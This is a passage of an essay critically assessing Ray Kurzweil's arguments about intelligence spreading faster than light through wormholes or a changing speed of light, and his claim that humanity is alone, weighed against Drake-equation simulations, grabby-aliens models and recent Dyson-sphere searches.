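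In March 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument team, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. Combined with other measurements, its data favoured weakening over constant dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which set of supernovae was included. Physicists usually want five before they call something a discovery. If the weakening is real and w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, ends up above −1/3 for good, there is no event horizon to limit how far intelligence can spread. On Kurzweil's long timetable, the spread would then never finish. Measurements of the past cannot show that w will end up there. Ord adds that most matter may have decayed by the time anyone reached the farthest places.

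### Looking for a way around the limit

Kurzweil first dismisses three effects that look faster than light. Experimenters had timed photons at nearly twice the speed of light, which he attributes to quantum uncertainty about a photon's position. Galaxies beyond a certain distance recede from us faster than light because the space between us is expanding. Entangled particles, which share a quantum state, give matching results however far apart they are. The physicist Nicolas Gisin sent pairs of entangled photons through optical fibres across Geneva until they were seven miles apart. Each photon then randomly passed through a glass plate or bounced off it, and both photons in a pair always did the same. Nobody can use this effect to send a message, because nobody can choose the result, but two people can use the shared random results as an encryption key. Kurzweil had made the same point in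 his 2002 talk.

He is more hopeful about wormholes, which are short tunnels between distant places. In 1988 the physicists Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever described how an advanced civilisation might make one. The physicist John Cramer retold the scheme for science fiction readers in *Wormholes and Time Machines* (1989). Quantum theory suggests that space on the smallest scale is a foam in which tiny wormholes constantly form and vanish. The civilisation would enlarge one of these and, in Cramer's account, hold it open with a pair of electrically charged spheres, one at each mouth. A ship would then tow one mouth away and leave the other at home.

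Kurzweil repeats Thorne's example of a ship that carries one mouth of a wormhole to Vega, a star 25 light-years away, at 99.995 percent of light speed, while the other mouth stays on Earth. Time on board runs a hundred times slower than on Earth, so the trip takes 25 years by clocks on Earth and three months by the ship's. The two mouths keep the same time when compared through the wormhole, so somebody on Earth can step in three months after the launch and walk out at Vega. Kurzweil concludes that engineers could quickly set up links even to places "millions of billions of light years away".

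Wormholes could not take intelligence past the event horizon, because the ship carrying one end flies slower than light and can never cross it. They also would not make intelligence spread sooner. Someone who steps through the wormhole three months after the launch comes out at Vega 25 years after the launch. If the ship had gone to a galaxy ten billion light-years away, nanobots that entered the wormhole in 2190 would emerge more than ten billion years in the future. People in the twenty-second century could visit a universe full of intelligence, but filling it would have taken as long as it would without wormholes.

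If the ship brings its mouth of the wormhole home, the wormhole becomes a time machine. After a return trip to Vega, fifty years have passed on Earth but six months on the ship. Anyone who walked into the returned mouth would come out of the other forty-nine and a half years earlier. Cramer wrote that general relativity forbids neither faster-than-light travel nor time travel by wormhole, but that if one is possible, so is the other. He thought that if causes must always come before effects, a future theory of quantum gravity would have to rule out such wormholes.

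The tunnel must also be kept open. An ordinary wormhole pinches shut before even light can get through, and preventing this takes negative energy, a region with less energy than empty space. Quantum physics allows a little of this, for example between two metal plates placed very close together. Kurzweil writes of enlarging a wormhole by "adding energy", without mentioning that hardest requirement. He cites improvements by the physicist Matt Visser, but those in *Traversable wormholes (1989)* only let the traveller avoid touching the exotic matter that supplies the negative energy, which the wormhole still needs. Kurzweil also mentions a suggestion that the Big Bang left natural wormholes all over the universe, but nobody has found one.

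More recent theory makes wormholes look more possible but less useful. *Humanly traversable wormholes*, by the physicists Juan Maldacena and Alexey Milekhin (2020), describes a wormhole that joins the interiors of two black holes with opposite magnetic charge. Quantum fields circulating along the magnetic field lines supply the negative energy it needs. A person could cross the galaxy in less than a second by their own watch, while tens of thousands of years passed outside. Seen from outside, the trip always takes longer than light would take to go around, so this kind of wormhole doesn't allow faster-than-light travel and cannot become a time machine.

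Their human-sized version relies on an unconfirmed theory with an extra dimension. It also has to be extremely clean and cold, because anything that falls in, even a stray photon, becomes about a trillion times more energetic. They know of no plausible way to make one. *Axial-metric/polar-gauge perturbations of the Maldacena-Milekhin-Popov wormhole* (2026) continues work on a related design.

Kurzweil says that a wormhole a few microns wide would be wide enough, since only nanobots and information have to pass through. Maldacena and Milekhin consider a mouth about fifty microns in radius, which would weigh roughly as much as the Moon. By their formula, the tidal pull between the two ends of a nanobot one micron long would be more than 10<sup>18</sup> times the Earth's gravity, which no machine made of atoms could survive. Maldacena and Milekhin suggest sending signals through the wormhole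 instead.

Kurzweil's other idea is to change the speed of light. He cites an analysis of Oklo, a natural nuclear reactor that ran in Gabon two billion years ago, which suggested that light speed had since changed by 4.5 parts in 10<sup>8</sup>. He also cites the astronomer John Webb, who reported in 2001, based on light from 68 quasars, that the fine-structure constant had varied. This constant sets the strength of electromagnetism and is calculated partly from the speed of light. Kurzweil says that the findings need corroboration, but adds that engineers specialise in amplifying subtle effects.

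Neither finding has held up well. In 2006 Steve Lamoreaux, who had co-written the Oklo analysis, published with two colleagues a more realistic model of the reactor that was consistent with no change. In 2022 a team including Michael Murphy, who had worked with Webb on the quasars, measured one quasar with a much more precise instrument and found no change to within about two parts in a million. Even if a drift had been confirmed, engineers would still have needed a way to control it. To fill the reachable universe in two centuries, they would have to make light about a hundred million times faster.

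### What survives if light speed holds

Two early readers thought this material was beside the point. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had "quibbles" with the passages on faster-than-light travel but praised Kurzweil for not basing his conclusions on them. John Walker complained on Fourmilab that the "speculative physics" has no bearing on the Singularity and might lead readers to dismiss the whole idea as another woolly speculation. They are right about the Singularity, which would happen on Earth. But intelligence could fill the universe before 2200, as Kurzweil predicts, only if it spread faster than light, and nothing physicists have learned since 2005 makes that more likely.

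The expansion could still begin when Kurzweil predicts, if the engineering is ready, and could cover the Milky Way in about 100,000 years. His idea that the universe will wake up as a whole is less plausible. Ord calculates that a probe sent now could go no farther than 8.2 billion light-years and still get a report back to Earth, so a civilisation that filled everything within the event horizon could never act as a single mind. In about 150 billion years, even neighbouring groups of galaxies will permanently lose contact with each other.

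Kurzweil expects the search for a way around the speed of light to become "a primary preoccupation" of the twenty-second century. By Ord's figures, the search is less urgent, because each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of those within reach. A civilisation could work on the problem for a million years before setting out and lose only about 0.02 percent of what it could have reached.

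## Why Kurzweil thinks we are alone

Astronomers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) mostly listen for radio signals from other stars. Many of them reason that even if very few planets produce a technological species, our galaxy has so many stars that it should contain thousands or millions of civilisations. Kurzweil calls this the SETI assumption. Yet nobody has found any sign of these civilisations. Scientists call this conflict the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was.

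Kurzweil resolves the paradox by giving up the assumption. Kurzweil sketched the argument in his 2002 talk and developed it in the 2005 book. It has four premises:

1. If civilisations are common, they arose at very different times, so most of those ahead of us are ahead by millions or billions of years.
2. A civilisation needs only a few centuries to get from its first machines to using the full power of its star.
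3. It then expands at close to the speed of light, and is hard to overlook.
4. We see nothing of the kind.

Kurzweil concludes that there is probably no other civilisation in our light sphere, the region from which light has had time to reach us, and that humanity is "in the lead".

The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the power they use. A Type II civilisation uses all the power of its star, and a Type III all the power of its galaxy, about 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> watts for ours. Kurzweil expects humanity to reach Type II by the twenty-second century. SETI researchers say they have searched only a tiny part of the sky and of the possible frequencies. Kurzweil replies that even one advanced civilisation would give off billions or trillions of signals as a by-product of its computing, so a partial search should have found some.

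### What the Drake equation can settle

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake proposed estimating the number of civilisations by multiplying a series of factors. Kurzweil works through the equation twice:

| Factor | Optimistic | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the Milky Way | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Planets per such star that could support life | 2 | 0.1 |
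| Share of those on which life evolves | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Share of those on which intelligence evolves | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Share of those that develop radio | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the universe's age spent transmitting | 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| **Civilisations transmitting now** | **1,250,000** | **1.25** |

Changing four guesses makes the answer a million times smaller. Kurzweil concludes, reasonably, that the equation mainly shows how uncertain the estimates are.

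Kurzweil's cautious estimate of about one civilisation fits his view that we are alone only because it counts civilisations transmitting at the same time, each for 10,000 years. Without that limit, the same guesses imply that 1.25 million civilisations have developed radio in the Milky Way so far. On Kurzweil's view, each would have become impossible to miss within a century or two. For humanity to be the first in the galaxy, the product of the other factors must be about a million times smaller than even his cautious guesses imply.

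*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that values that small are quite plausible. It starts with a toy example in which nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, are multiplied together. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives one civilisation per billion stars, or a hundred in a galaxy of 100 billion, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. If each factor instead varies at random over its range, 21 percent of simulated galaxies are empty, because a few low factors can make the whole product very small.

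They then did the same with realistic ranges. The widest was for the origin of life, where they judged the scientific uncertainty to span at least 200 powers of ten. Before considering any observations, they found a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Adding the evidence that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy raised these to 99.6 and 85 percent. This is the best support for Kurzweil's conclusion, and it does not depend on the law of accelerating returns.

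That result depends on the enormous range for the origin of life. De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, ran a similar simulation with a much narrower range and found a 99.5 percent chance that artificial intelligence is the dominant detectable intelligence in the universe, and almost no chance that the universe is empty. When he assumed that life is extremely rare, the chance of an empty universe rose to about 70 percent. He preferred the narrow range because theories that need a universe far larger than the one we can observe are untestable. That is a practical reason to leave them out of a simulation, but it does not make them less likely to be true.

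### Slow expansion would be enough

Before Kurzweil, others had taken the lack of any sign of aliens as evidence that we are alone. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) traces the argument to Michael Hart, who wrote in 1975 that the absence of aliens on Earth is evidence against old, expanding civilisations. In 1980 Frank Tipler added self-replicating probes to the argument and concluded that intelligent aliens do not exist. Sagan and Newman replied that a wise civilisation would not build machines that might overrun the galaxy.

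Hart and Tipler's arguments work with a slower timetable than Kurzweil's. Ivliev calculates that probes travelling at 1 percent of light speed could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, a thousandth of its age. If other civilisations are hundreds of millions of years ahead of us, Kurzweil's argument would still work even if they took two million years to reach Type II, rather than his "few centuries".

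The premise that other civilisations would be far ahead of us also holds up well. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) cites an estimate that the median age of civilisations in the galaxy would be about 1.7 billion years, even allowing for gamma-ray bursts that sterilised planets early on. The premise that they would expand and that we would notice is doubtful.

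### Reasons that apply to every civilisation

Kurzweil could believe that a few civilisations destroy themselves soon after they discover radio, or hide, or watch us without interfering. He does not believe that any such explanation could hold for every one out of billions.

This is a good answer if each civilisation succeeds or fails independently. If each of a billion civilisations had only a one-in-a-million chance of becoming visible, we should still see about a thousand. But the answer doesn't work if the same cause stops them all. For example, if interstellar probes cannot work, having a billion civilisations doesn't make it any more likely that one of them will build a working probe.

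Sandberg and colleagues also distinguish between individual and systematic reasons for seeing nothing. Suppose someone thinks a crowded universe and an empty one are equally likely, and that there is a 20 percent chance that some common cause would hide every civilisation in a crowded universe. After seeing nothing, they should still give the crowded universe a one in six chance. Raising the number of civilisations from a million to a billion does not change this figure.

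There are several candidates for a common cause:

- In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum suggest that no civilisation can sustain exponential growth, so those that try collapse and the survivors spread slowly or stay at home.
- On the "dark forest" hypothesis, which Ellery discusses, every civilisation hides because any stranger might destroy it. They would all reach this decision for the same strategic reason.
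- Michael Garrett has proposed, according to Ivliev, that civilisations develop advanced AI before they can settle other planets, and that it destroys them. But the AI might survive its makers, and it could expand as well as they could.
- Sergey Popov argues that civilisations will leave large decisions to AI, which will see no point in expanding for prestige.

John Smart's transcension hypothesis is the hardest alternative for Kurzweil to dismiss. Smart suggests that advanced civilisations turn inward, towards ever denser computing, and finally leave this universe for new ones they create. Kurzweil describes the idea but does not specifically rebut it. It is close to his own thinking, since he also considers black holes the ultimate computers and speculates about expanding into new universes. He could reply that inward growth eventually reaches a physical limit, but a civilisation that could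 move to a new universe would still not have to expand into this one.

Ivliev has a better reply. He argues that a civilisation could turn inward and still send out backups in case of disaster. By his figures, accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to 1 percent of light speed takes 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules, about nine hours of the sunlight falling on one square kilometre near the Earth. If expansion takes so little energy, a single dissenting group could start it. This is a strong objection to any theory in which civilisations stay at home only because they prefer to, though it doesn't apply if a physical barrier stops them from expanding.

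Kurzweil cannot rule out in principle that a common cause stops all civilisations from expanding, because he relies on a common cause himself. He assumes that the law of accelerating returns leads every technological species to expand within a few centuries.

### Turning the argument around

We have seen no alien civilisations, so they cannot be common if all of them soon expand where we can see them. Kurzweil concludes that they are not common. A critic can conclude instead that they never reach a Singularity, or that they reach it and do not expand. In a sympathetic review on Christian Sauvé's website, *The Singularity is Near, Ray Kurzweil*, the reviewer asks, "why haven't we seen any evidence of alien Singularities?" The reviewer believes in accelerating technology, but calls Kurzweil's answer that we are first "pat" and one of the least satisfying parts of the book.

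How much the empty sky should lower someone's confidence in each assumption depends on how confident they were beforehand. In one calculation, Sandberg and colleagues assumed a 50 percent chance that Type III civilisations are technologically possible. Finding none in a survey of 100,000 galaxies then raised the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38 to 54 percent. The same figures imply that the chance of Type III civilisations being possible falls from 50 to just under 30 percent. Someone who was 95 percent sure they were possible would still be about 89 percent sure after the survey.

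Kurzweil hardly doubts the Singularity or the expansion, so he takes the empty sky almost entirely as evidence that civilisations are rare. Sandberg and colleagues mostly support him. They find that the lack of evidence for aliens lowers the median estimate of how likely life is to arise by a factor of between 7 and 10<sup>37</sup>, but lowers the estimated lifetime of civilisations by a factor of two at most. They conclude that an empty sky is only very weak evidence that humanity will die out soon or that interstellar travel is impossible. They add that this would change if the chance of a civilisation becoming detectable were radically uncertain. That chance is surely radically uncertain for the kind of civilisation Kurzweil describes.

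The reversal should make Kurzweil less confident in his forecast, though it does not refute him. He uses the silence as evidence about aliens but never lowers his confidence in the forecast because of it. If astronomers find life that began independently on another planet, the objection will become much stronger, because it will be harder to explain the silence by saying that life rarely begins.

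### Whether the anthropic principle explains being first

Kurzweil admits that being first seems "very unlikely", given how many planets probably have life. He answers with the anthropic principle, the idea that observers can only find themselves in conditions that allow observers to exist, such as laws of physics that permit life. By a "similar anthropic principle", he says, we are in the lead, because otherwise we would not be here discussing it.

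The comparison does not work as it stands, because a civilisation can exist without being first. Nobody can observe a universe without life, but the second or the thousandth civilisation to arise could observe its universe and discuss why it was not first.

Kurzweil's own premise about expansion can repair the argument. If the first civilisation in a region soon takes all the matter there, no later one can develop, so anybody who finds the region around them untouched must be the first there. This explains why we do not live in another civilisation's territory, but not why anybody evolved here. It also allows for any number of civilisations elsewhere, each the first in its own region.

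Kurzweil does not really need the principle, because if humanity is the only civilisation, it is also the first. Being first is unlikely only if there are many civilisations, and he has just argued that there are not.

### Why fast expansion is hard to see

If civilisations expand as fast as Kurzweil expects, an empty sky is weaker evidence that we are alone than it seems. Suppose a civilisation starts out a billion light-years away and spreads at 99 percent of light speed. Ignoring the expansion of space, its first light takes a billion years to reach us, and its probes arrive about ten million years later. Astronomers could see it coming only during those ten million years.

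The physicist S. Jay Olson has worked out what this means for the whole universe. His first paper on the subject, *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), lists Kurzweil's book among its references. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, assumes that civilisations appear at random and all expand at the same speed v, as a fraction of light speed. If they have already filled a fraction h of the universe, the chance that we can see at least one is 1 − (1 − h)<sup>1/v³ − 1</sup>. This gives:

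| Expansion speed | Chance of seeing one if 10% of the universe is full | Chance if 63% is full |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 52% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 10% | 61% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 3% |

Olson treats 63 percent as a rough upper bound on how much of the universe could already be full without making humanity's arrival implausibly late. Even if that much were full, with civilizations expanding at 99 percent of light speed, we would probably see nothing.

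In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how full the universe is. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands quickly and visibly changes the regions it occupies. Their model has three parameters: how often such civilisations appear, how fast they expand, and how steeply their chance of appearing rises with time.

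The third parameter comes from the theory that evolution had to pass through several very unlikely steps. If there are n steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to T<sup>n</sup>. Hanson and colleagues use a middle value of six for n, based partly on how soon life appeared on Earth and how long the planet will remain habitable. With n that high, most civilisations should arise far in the future, around small stars that last for trillions of years, unless such stars cannot support advanced life. Humanity therefore looks surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that civilisations have to arise before others occupy all the available space.

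"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates how often grabby civilisations appear by treating our own date as typical of the dates when such civilisations start. Since we see none, it infers that they expand at more than half the speed of light. In its simulations, they already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

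These figures depend on treating one civilisation, ours, as typical, and on small stars being able to support advanced life. I trust them much less than the general point that fast expansion is hard to see. But if they are even roughly right, Kurzweil is correct that we are alone in our neighbourhood but wrong to extend this to the whole universe. Probes travelling at 99 percent of light speed would already have reached us from about 97 percent of our light sphere, counting both space and time, so it is reasonable to conclude that almost nobody started expanding from there. It does not follow that we lead "in the universe", as he then says. Our descendants would fill well under 1 percent of the galaxies within reach before they met another civilisation.

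When critics suggest that other civilisations are outside our light sphere, Kurzweil replies that SETI would then fail anyway. This supports his prediction that SETI will fail, but not his claim that we are first. His bet on faster-than-light travel also makes it harder to explain why we have seen no sign of other civilisations. If civilisations could get around the speed of light within a few centuries, any sufficiently old civilisation in the universe could have reached us. Either no such civilisation exists, or none has managed to travel faster than light, or none has wanted to come here.

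### Searches for shells and probes

A shell of computers around a star would give off the energy it absorbs as waste heat, which astronomers look for in infrared light. Ellery reports that searches of data from two infrared satellites, IRAS and ISO, found no such shells. The survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 percent of the starlight.

In 2024, Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, picked out seven candidates from about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. All seven are red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars, and looked too bright at wavelengths of 12 and 22 micrometres. Their light was consistent with a partial shell absorbing 7 to 17 percent of each star's output.

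Distant galaxies now look like a better explanation for the extra infrared light. Astronomers had found radio sources, a sign of a background galaxy, near three candidates, and *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) follows up one of them. The James Webb Space Telescope observed two others in July and September 2025. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) found a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. The older WISE satellite, which had recorded the extra light, could not separate objects that close together. A shell around either star would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across.

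The other five candidates are still unresolved. In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined all seven candidates and three similar stars, found that they were ordinary red dwarfs, and had no clear explanation for the remaining cases. But *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that hot, dusty galaxies are common enough to account for all seven by chance.

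These results are consistent with Kurzweil's conclusion but add little support for it. On his premises, an old civilisation anywhere in the Milky Way would have reached the sun long ago, and he points out that our solar system "has not yet been turned into someone else's computer". Infrared surveys can also miss cold shells. A shell at 30 degrees above absolute zero, about 170 times as wide as the Earth's orbit, could radiate away all the sun's power at wavelengths much longer than those Project Hephaistos used.

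Ivliev thinks expansion would be quiet in any case. A civilisation could send small probes, use little power and leave most matter alone. Starting with about one probe a year, it could have between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years without building any shells. Ivliev still agrees with Kurzweil that probably no old civilisation capable of this arose near enough to reach us, but bases this on the absence of known probes as well as on the quiet sky.

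Few people have looked for such probes. Ellery suggests starting with the Moon, where visiting machines might have built nuclear reactors from local materials. These would leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which future lunar prospectors could measure. He expects traces of mining on asteroids to be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes. Dormant nanobots of the size Kurzweil imagines would be even harder to find. Although we can be confident that nobody has converted the solar system, someone could have visited it without our noticing.
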